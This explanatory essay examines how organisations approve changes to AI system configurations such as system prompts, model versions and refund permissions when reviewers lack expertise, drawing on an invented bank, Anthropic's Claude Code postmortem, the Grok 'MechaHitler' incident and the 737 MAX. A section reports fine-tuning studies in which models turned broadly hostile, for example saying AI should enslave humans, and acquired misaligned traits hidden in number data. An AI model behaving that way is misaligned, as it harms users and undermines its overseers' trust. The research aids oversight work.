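# Approving Changes to AI System Configurations When Reviewers May Lack the Expertise

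## What an AI system's configuration is and how changes to it are approved

A company that uses a language model usually rents it from a vendor such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Its own engineers write the software around the model, including the chat window, the login and the connection to customer records. A third layer, which engineers call the configuration, sits between the model and the software. It consists of written instructions, settings, permissions and the choice of model, and it determines much of what users get. Engineers can change the configuration by editing a single sentence, and in most organisations somebody has to approve the edit before it reaches customers.

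The US standards agency NIST defines configuration very broadly, as the conditions, parameters and specifications that can describe or arrange an information system. A narrower definition suits AI systems better. The configuration is everything besides the application code that fixes how a deployed AI system behaves. Take an online bank, invented for illustration, whose support assistant answers customers in a chat window and can pay small refunds:

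| Part of the configuration | What it fixes | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model writes the answers | The vendor's release from last spring |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before the customer's message | "Do not give investment advice" |
| Default settings | Values that apply unless someone changes them | A maximum length for each answer |
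| Tool permissions | What the system may do besides write text | Paying refunds of up to $50 |
| Data sources | Where the system looks things up | The current fee schedule |
| Filters | What the software blocks on the way in or out | Any reply containing a full card number |
| Routing | Which model or person handles which request | Reports of a stolen card go to a human |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives much the same list of settings that shape a live system, and it also uses a fictional bank as its example, with an assistant that advises on mortgages. The baseline is the recorded, approved version of all these parts, and people compare proposed changes against it. NIST defines a *baseline configuration* as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and that can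 afterwards be changed only through a change control procedure.

The system prompt attracts the most public attention. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and found that they resemble settings files more than the admissions of company values they are often taken for. By its automatic classification, about 58% of the words dealt with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety policy. These figures are rough, because most of the prompts are unverifiable leaks or reconstructions, and the classifier picked the right category for only 35 of 48 passages in a small check. Anthropic's own published prompts are more reliable evidence. Across 12 dated releases for its Sonnet models, each new version added or removed 1,319 words on average, so whoever approves a revision of that size has several pages of changed instructions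 to read.

### Configuration, retraining and code

Retraining changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a company's own examples, also changes them. A configuration change leaves the weights as they are. A change to application code alters the program around the model, as when an engineer repairs a button in the chat window. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, warns of "silent logic shifts" after retraining, where a model behaves differently and nobody has documented how. Editing a prompt can have the same effect, without a training run to alert anyone to the change.

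These distinctions are less clear when the model version changes. When the bank moves to its vendor's new model, an engineer edits one setting, the model's name. To the bank this is a configuration change, but it also brings in different weights, which the vendor may have trained for months. The bank may have little choice about when to move, because vendors withdraw their proprietary models in a cycle of roughly 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), and every product built on a withdrawn model has to switch to another.

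An AI system can change even when nobody at the bank edits its configuration. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that vendors can update the weights, safety policies or serving machinery of a hosted model while its name stays the same. It cites Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. In the paper's own small trial, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent update, though ordinary randomness in the model's output would explain a single failure just as well. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a vendor's release is not a change event inside the institution that uses the model, so ordinary change control would not catch it. Nobody at the bank writes or requests the change, so reviewers have nothing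 to approve.

Configuration also overlaps with application code. Many teams keep prompts in the same repository (the shared, versioned store of a project's files) as the program. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) found that 59.7% of the commits, or saved sets of edits, that changed a prompt came during the development of new features, so a reviewer may well find a reworded instruction in a large batch of code. Other teams store prompts outside the code. *AURA* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in recommendation services, keeps its prompts in a database, where engineers can change a prompt or restore an old one without redeploying the program. A review process that covers only the code will miss these edits.

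Where a rule is stored also affects how reliably the system follows it. The bank's program checks every refund against a stored limit of $50, so the system can't issue a larger one. If the limit were only a sentence in the system prompt, the model would probably follow it most of the time, but a cleverly worded message might get a larger refund approved. Raising the limit looks like the same edit in both cases, but it is riskier when the limit is only in the prompt.

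### From request to live service

Suppose a manager at the bank notices that customers on phones give up on long replies, and asks for a new line in the system prompt: "Keep answers short." An engineer, the author of the change, writes the line and opens a pull request.

GitHub is a widely used service for storing and reviewing code. Its *About pull requests* explains that a pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch, an isolated working copy of the files, into another. The pull request gathers the author's description, colleagues' comments, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows line by line what the author has added and removed. The diff for this edit is one line long, so the description has to explain why the manager wants the line, which customers it affects, and what the author thinks could go wrong.

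A reviewer then examines the change and may ask for a different wording. Meanwhile, the bank tests the change. Tests of ordinary code check that the program still produces the right results, but the useful test for an AI system is an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tasks on which the team scores the system's behaviour before and after the change. The bank's suite might hold a few hundred past customer questions. The team mainly looks for regressions, which are things the assistant did acceptably before and does worse now. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to prompts, models and interfaces among the things that can disrupt behaviour a team had already accepted.

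The next step is the sign-off, the recorded act by which an approver, the person with the authority to do so, lets the change go live. In a small team the reviewer is often also the approver, but the approver must be someone other than the author. This rule is called separation (or segregation) of duties. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, describes it as a common regulatory requirement, meant to ensure that no individual controls the process from end to end. DORA recommends meeting it through review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, rather than through a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that approves or rejects changes.

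NIST's *SoD* (separation of duty) entry gives the example that the person who prepares a paycheck should not also authorise it. The rule is meant to stop one person from misusing a system alone, and it works well for paychecks because a second clerk can compare the sum with the hours worked. But the rule does not require the second person to understand what they are authorising, and although this hardly matters for a paycheck, it might matter a great deal for a change to an AI system.

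Software can enforce the rule. On GitHub, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and reviews by Copilot, the company's AI assistant, do not count towards the required approvals, according to *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. A team can also require approval from a code owner, the person designated for a given set of files, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. It can have an approval lapse if anyone edits the change afterwards, because GitHub records the exact diff that the reviewer approved. By default, these restrictions do not apply to the repository's administrators. People can also bypass the review process. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of its Grok chatbot in a way that circumvented the existing review, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

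Once the approver has signed, the bank can release the new line in stages, starting with, say, 5% of customers and widening the share only if the measurements stay good. Ge and colleagues describe a related practice at Anthropic, where an update could interrupt the research assistant partway through a long task. The team kept the old and new versions running together and gradually shifted traffic to the new one. During the release, the bank monitors complaints, refunds and how often customers ask for a human. If these measurements worsen, it can roll back to the previous approved configuration. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to record in advance who has the authority to do this. Rolling back a prompt line may take minutes, but it will not undo what customers have already done because of wrong answers.

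### Three edits in one week

The change to shorter answers goes through on Monday. On Wednesday the bank raises the assistant's refund limit from $50 to $500 because customers with larger claims wait days for a human. On Friday it switches to the vendor's new model version because the vendor will soon withdraw the old one. Engineers write all three edits, each a line or two long. The same product manager, who decides what the assistant should do for customers and in what order to build it, approves them.

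Judging Monday's edit takes some knowledge of how language models respond to instructions. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with neutral system prompts and with prompts that asked for brevity. The request for brevity significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17, by up to 20%. They attribute this to a model needing room to reject a false claim properly. A customer who writes "since transfers are always reversible, how do I cancel mine?" needs a correction first, and a short reply may leave it out. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect today is uncertain, and it varies between models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' answers by 15%. The new line may also conflict with an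 existing one. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 prompts, though they caution that the two need not contradict each other.

A specialist in language models would be little help with Wednesday's change, because anyone can read a refund limit and judging it takes knowledge of fraud and finance. Suppose ten dishonest claims a week succeed at the old limit of $50, for a loss of $500. If the same ten people now claim the new maximum of $500, the loss is $5,000. But $500 is worth the trouble to people who would not have bothered for $50, and if dishonest claims rise fivefold, the weekly loss is $25,000. The bank has to weigh this loss against the staff time it saves and the honest customers it stops annoying. Somebody who knows the bank's refund history could replace these invented figures with real ones. The evaluation suite probably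 could not, since it consists of past questions, none of which came from people attracted by the higher limit.

Friday's edit requires skill in evaluation, which means designing a comparison between two systems and interpreting the results. The new model may be better on average, as the vendor will presumably say, and still be worse on some questions. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put the same test items to old and new versions of commercial models 50 times each. In all nine comparisons, the new version was reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. The regression rate also depends on the customer's own prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found regressions of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another after a move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5. The models in that study judged search results, which is very different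 from customer support, so the bank cannot assume the same percentages. It has to run its own test and decide how many questions to ask, how often to repeat them, and which regressions to accept.

Many teams seem not to test at all when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications that had moved off withdrawn models. Only 4.5% of the commit messages for these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the commits added a line of test code. Some developers will have tested without recording it, but it seems unlikely that most did.

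The three edits also interact. By Friday evening, the new model is following Monday's instruction and paying refunds up to Wednesday's limit. Perhaps nobody has tested the model with that instruction. If refunds jump at the weekend, the bank will struggle to tell which edit caused the increase.

The product manager has relevant knowledge of what customers complain about, what the bank has promised them, and what a delay would cost. She may know nothing about how models react to a request for brevity, how refund fraud works, or how to compare two model versions. The bank could find an expert for each edit, but its process requires only an approval from someone other than the author, so hers is enough. Her three approvals look alike in the record, and they would look the same if she had understood every line. The bank would have broken its own rules by skipping them, but it is much less clear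 whether its customers would have been any worse off.

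## Why reading a change does not show what it will do

The bank's product manager understands Monday's line, "Keep answers short", and knows which complaint it is supposed to fix. But she can't say how the assistant will behave once the line is in the prompt. It might leave out a fee, for instance.

An approver can therefore understand what a change says and why somebody made it without knowing what it will do to the system's behaviour. A clerk who reads "$2,000" on a paycheck knows what will arrive in the account. But the effect of a prompt depends on how a particular model responds to the words, and nobody can reliably predict that from the wording. Specialists guess better than product managers, but they also get it wrong, including when they work for the company that trained the model.

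### Three changes to Claude Code

For several weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, whose weights had stayed the same.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed to freeze. In the company's own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so its engineers knew the change would lower quality, but they misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent, and most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic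 made the setting easier to see. The company reversed the change on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts this among three faults that internal testing failed to catch. That seems unfair, because the tests had detected the drop in intelligence and Anthropic had accepted it in exchange for speed.

The second change went out on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, which gives it a record of why it made its previous edits. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of that record. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

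This change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests, automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

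The third change closely resembles the bank's. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt. The line asked for at most 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or opens a file) and at most 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and the line went live with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

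A reviewer probably could not have found that 3% by reading. The line is clear, the reason for it is sensible, and the exception for tasks that need more detail looks like the safeguard a careful reviewer would ask for. Anthropic's engineers had written the prompt and knew why they wanted shorter text, and their colleagues had trained the model, but they discovered the effect only after they widened their set of measurements.

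The timing made the faults harder to separate. The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April. The prompt line went live six days after the caching fix, so some users must have thought the old problem had returned. Each change also affected a different slice of traffic. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and, according to InfoQ, found that the assistant had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. She described the symptoms in detail, but they could not have shown on their own that there were three causes.

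### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames an update to an upstream code path, meaning code that runs before the chatbot does. The update went in at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, ones the company had meant to retire. It was live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the company's remark that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On this account the fault lay entirely in the configuration.

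xAI found the responsible lines only afterwards, through ablations and other experiments. One line told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and a reviewer might well have stopped at it. The other two look harmless. One asked Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and the other said "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". Many companies would want both from a chatbot on social media. But in a thread full of hateful posts, matching the tone meant producing more hate, and xAI concluded that Grok had put consistency with the thread ahead of refusing.

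xAI's explanation is easy to follow in hindsight, but people who read the prompt before xAI gave it suspected a different cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line that xAI had added to its public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That was a reasonable inference from the text and the dates, and it may be partly right. xAI did not list that line among the causes, but outsiders have only the company's word for this because they could not rerun the system as it stood that night, and the company had an interest in blaming old code.

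The update also shows a limit of the diff. If an edit to one file causes the program to load old instructions from another, the diff shows only the edit, so a reviewer could understand every changed line without seeing the instructions that caused the harm.

Ablation can give surprising results even on a short prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a word problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. The researchers removed one component of the prompt at a time and sampled five answers. All five answers changed when they removed the requirement to convert units, but only one changed when they removed the puzzle's size and the workers' speeds, which the model needed for the calculation. Most readers would expect an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one to affect the answer, but removing it changed none of the five.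 Five samples of one puzzle are only an illustration, but they show why engineers remove a line and rerun the system rather than argue about what the line does.

### Edits that interact

Removing or testing one edit at a time works well when each edit has the same effect whatever else is in the configuration, but an edit's effect often depends on the others. Anthropic, for example, says the line that set its length limits did damage "in combination with other prompt changes".

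Suppose the bank adds the line "Keep answers short" and also switches to a new model, which follows the line literally where the old one followed it loosely. The line only trims some padding from the old model's answers, and the new model works well without the line. With both changes, the assistant drops the warning that a transfer can't be reversed. The bank could test each change alone against its baseline, get good results both times, and release the combination without noticing that the warning is missing.

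Each edit is either included or left out, so *n* edits give 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible configurations. Three edits give 8 and ten give 1,024. Testing the baseline and each edit alone covers *n* + 1 of them, which is 4 of the 8 for three edits and 11 of the 1,024 for ten. If the bank's suite has 300 questions, running it on all 1,024 configurations produces 307,200 answers to score.

To measure an interaction, researchers compare the real score of a combination with the score they would get by adding up the separate effects:

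interaction = actual score − (baseline score + sum of the separate effects)

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured how three common kinds of instruction interact: an output format, a persona such as "senior developer", and language about urgency. Each kind had three levels, including none, and the researchers tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no added instructions. If the separate effects of a JSON format (a standard layout for data), an expert persona and moderate urgency had added up, it would have solved 85.4% with all three together. It solved 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 percentage points.

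The paper describes this as a large degradation, but 73.2% is almost exactly the model's score with a bare prompt. Combining the three instructions eliminated the gains predicted from testing each one separately, but did little or no harm. The effect also depended on the model. On GPT-4o-mini, all eight of the full three-way combinations scored below the prediction, while the two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent shortfall. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave more like GPT-4.1.

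Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested larger pieces of configuration by switching five components of an AI agent (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) on and off in all 32 combinations. A small Llama model answering research questions scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score but raised the score of a model roughly nine times its size. The full set did not beat the best smaller set in any setting Liu tested.

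Some of Liu's results favour testing one change at a time. A model that added up the separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between the 32 configurations, and it predicted unseen configurations better than a model that included pairwise interactions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable system he tried, the differences were within noise. So the effects of many edits probably do just add up. But an approver can't tell from the text of the edits whether their effects will add up or interact.

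The bank plans to release only one configuration, so it does not need to test all 1,024 to protect its customers. Testing that one as a whole against the baseline would catch a harmful interaction, provided the suite contains the right questions. The bank would need ablations to find out which edits were responsible. If different edits reach different customers on different days, as happened with Claude Code, several combinations are live at once and the bank has to test each of them.

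### Small edits, large and missing effects

Engineers noticed the problem before language models were in wide use. Sculley and colleagues, writing in 2015 about their experience at Google, called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, give the example of an engineer who changes one input's default value from 0 to −1 and finds that the whole system behaves differently. According to *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018), such effects occur because machine-learning systems entangle their signals and parameters, so a change to one part affects how the system uses the rest.

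Prompts have the same property. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews work from 2021 onwards in which models' answers shifted with formatting, the order of examples, and irrelevant text. More recent experiments found that an edit can also have much less effect than a reviewer would expect from its wording. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of the time programming tasks and altered the wording. When they reversed the meaning of a single word, changing what the task required, only 54% of the answers changed to match. When they deleted 90% of the prompt, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases, perhaps because they recognised familiar problems.

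An instruction such as "Keep answers short" can help or hurt, depending on the model and the question. Le Jeune and colleagues found that requests for brevity weakened many models' resistance to misinformation, and Anthropic's length limits hurt coding. But in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, a similar instruction raised the accuracy of large models by 26 points. However, that experiment used only 115 problems on which large models had done worse than small ones, and long-windedness was a likely reason. Even within that set, brevity did not narrow the gap on reading-comprehension questions.

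An agent can also follow an instruction without achieving its purpose. Many software teams keep a file, often named AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents about the project, and the agents' makers recommend it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without such files. The agents followed the instructions well. They explored and tested more, which raised costs by over 20%, but they did not complete significantly more tasks. Developer-written files came with a gain of 2.4%, which could easily be chance. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit with two agents and suggests that they failed because they lacked programming skill, which knowing more about the project did not supply. It also cites earlier work in which the files reduced running time, so the evidence on cost is mixed. A reviewer of such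 a file could understand the text and the reason for it, correctly predict that the agent would follow it, and still be wrong about the result.

Expertise helps with some of this. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 variants of prompts and found that precise technical terms and explicit directions were associated with more consistent results. A tool that rewrote prompts along these lines cut the variation in code-generation scores by up to 40.7%. A skilled reviewer can therefore spot a vague line and ask for a more precise one. But rules of thumb do not carry over reliably between models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in two model families, edits to the second half of a prompt had more effect on smaller models, and edits to the first half had more effect on larger ones.

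### Side effects of fine-tuning

The approver sees a fine-tuned model as a new model name in the configuration. If she asks what is different about the model, she may get a description of the training data, which can be a very poor guide to what the model will do.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As the researchers expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time. But it also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

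The broad effect did not appear when the researchers trained a model on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for teaching purposes, for instance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the two sets of training text are nearly identical and differ in implied intent. A reviewer comparing them would see the added request but would have little reason to think it determined whether the model praised Nazi ideology.

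In another experiment, a reviewer reading the training data would have seen no sign of the behaviour it produced. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers and punctuation remained, then trained a second model on it. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model was misaligned, the second gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

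These experiments used unusual data, and models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not turn hostile. A bank that fine-tunes a model on polite support conversations has no particular reason to expect such effects. But the researchers who trained on insecure code were specialists who had chosen all of the data, and the result still surprised them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad effects as an open question. Measuring a model's internal activity may eventually predict these effects better than reading the change does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict the later misalignment from a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow training began.

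### How far ordinary software differs

A programmer might object that ordinary software has the same problem. People who edit large programs are often surprised by the results, a single wrong character can bring down a service, and companies test software because reading it isn't enough. Anthropic's caching bug supports this objection, because it was a mistake in ordinary code and got past more checks than the prompt line did.

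The two problems differed once they were discovered, though. After engineers found the caching bug, they could trace each step from the faulty code to the missing reasoning and see that their repair would stop it. A newer Claude model later found the same fault by reading the code, when Anthropic supplied the surrounding code as well. For the length limits, the postmortem gives a measurement but no comparable chain of steps. Even knowing the result, nobody has shown how to get from "25 words" and "100 words" to a loss of 3%. Anthropic's engineers would have to measure the line's effect again for each new model.

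Engineers also divide ordinary software into modules whose internal workings are hidden from one another, so a repair to the bank's login page should not affect refunds. Problems can still cross these boundaries, as with the caching bug that arose where three parts of Anthropic's system met, but the boundaries let a reviewer rule out many possible effects. A line in a system prompt can affect any reply because the model receives it with every message, whether the customer is asking about a fee or reporting a stolen card.

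Approvers can review some parts of an AI system's configuration as they would ordinary code. Because the bank's program enforces the refund limit, an approver can see from Wednesday's edit the most that a single refund can cost. The number of claims is still uncertain, but no more so than if a human clerk paid the refunds.

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change to ordinary code can often work it out with more time, more context or help from a more experienced colleague. For a prompt or a new model, that colleague can mainly suggest what to test. A specialist in language models who saw Monday's line would suggest asking the assistant questions that rest on a false belief, such as the one about reversing a transfer, but wouldn't know how many the assistant would get wrong until the bank had run them.

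## Deciding which changes need review

The specialist can suggest those questions only if someone shows her the change. In many organisations, changes labelled major go to an expert, while those labelled minor need only ordinary approval. The person who picks the label may be the change's author, filling in the request, or a manager who wants the change live by the end of the week.

Monday's three-word line changes no code and moves no money, so the bank's product manager would probably call it a wording change. To classify it differently, she would need to know that asking a model to be brief can make it worse at rejecting false claims, which is the kind of thing she would ask an expert about.

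Suppose 100 of the bank's edits in a year could harm customers. The person who labels edits sends 60 of these to an expert, who spots the problem in nine out of ten, so the bank catches 54. A perfect expert would raise that to 60. If the bank instead trained the labeller to send 90 of the 100, the same expert would catch 81. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the expert can't catch a problem in an edit she never sees. Sending her every edit would solve this in a small team, but in a large one she would have so many to read that she would start skimming.

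The bank can estimate how many changes labelled minor needed review by giving the expert a random sample of them. If she would have wanted to see 2 out of 50, the best guess is that 4% of the rest needed review too, although with so small a sample the true share could be from under 1% to about 14%.

### The 737 MAX

People who label a change usually know how much scrutiny each label will bring. At Boeing, a label that avoided extra scrutiny contributed to two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019.

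The MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It acted only when the nose angle and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. There it could act without a high g-force and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

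Boeing had an incentive to present MCAS as a small change. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee describes notes from a 2013 meeting, in which Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to act on its behalf agreed. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

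The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. Information about the function was scattered across many documents. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training, who needed that information to do their jobs, said they did not.

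A better label would have given more people a chance to question the assumption in Boeing's safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation within seconds and correct it. It might not have prevented the crashes, because an FAA engineer with all the information might still have accepted that assumption. Boeing's engineers decided how to present MCAS in 2013, three years before the function got most of its power. An organisation that labels a change when somebody proposes it should therefore check the label again before release, because the change may have grown since.

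### Four ways to draw the line

Regulators and AI companies have written tests for when a change needs a new review. In all four tests below, the organisation that makes or uses the system classifies the change first.

| Test | What calls for a fresh review | Who classifies | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose | The company responsible for the system | National market surveillance authorities |
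| US medical devices | A significant change outside a plan the regulator has authorised | The manufacturer | The Food and Drug Administration |
| US bank guidance | No fixed trigger | The bank | Supervisors, for unsafe practices or breaches of law |
| OpenAI's safety framework | An update that might reach a dangerous capability existing safeguards do not cover | The company's staff | Its leadership and board |

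Under the EU AI Act, a system that undergoes a *substantial modification* counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, sets out the two conditions for a change to count as substantial. First, the provider, the company legally responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment. Second, the change either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. If a customer makes such a change, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

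The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Providers have a good deal of control over which changes count as "foreseen". A provider that describes many possible changes in its first assessment will have fewer substantial modifications later, and CERRE calls the breadth of that description a strategic choice. The test is also unclear in some cases. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses a vendor-supplied settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off in its job-screening software. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data, and CERRE does not say whether the change is substantial. It wants the EU's AI Office to settle such cases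 in guidelines.

In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines make the provider responsible for deciding whether its system is high-risk. Market surveillance authorities supervise that decision, and Article 80 of the Act gives them a procedure for correcting a provider that wrongly classifies its system as not high-risk. They can correct the classification only if they learn about the system. CERRE finds that even a customer who modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider.

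**Medical devices.** In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For AI that its maker expects to update often, this would mean a stream of submissions. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers ask for permission in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

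- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The current edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps these three parts. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Some modifications still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

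The manufacturer decides whether an update fits the plan, but a wrong decision can lead to legal action. A manufacturer that releases an update that missed its pass mark has departed from the plan. The FDA writes that departures would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and lets the agency seek a seizure or an injunction. The guidance is not binding, but these powers come from statute.

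**Banks.** For 15 years, American banks managed the risks of their models under supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) applies the same text to the national banks the OCC supervises. In this guidance, a model is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting loan defaults.

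Under the guidance, the bank judges how material each model is, based on the model's purpose and how much depends on it, and checks it accordingly. The guidance has no equivalent of a substantial modification. How often and how much a model changes is one of several factors in deciding when to validate it again. The agencies expect objective experts to challenge models, but a bank will not face criticism solely for ignoring the guidance. Supervisors can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

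The agencies left generative and agentic AI, including chat assistants like the bank's, out of the guidance because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about such systems. For now, each bank has to decide how to govern them.

Developers of the most capable AI models have written safety frameworks that require them to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons. Early versions tied new tests to *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements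 made after training. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. A new system prompt uses no training compute, so a compute threshold on its own would never prompt a test of one.

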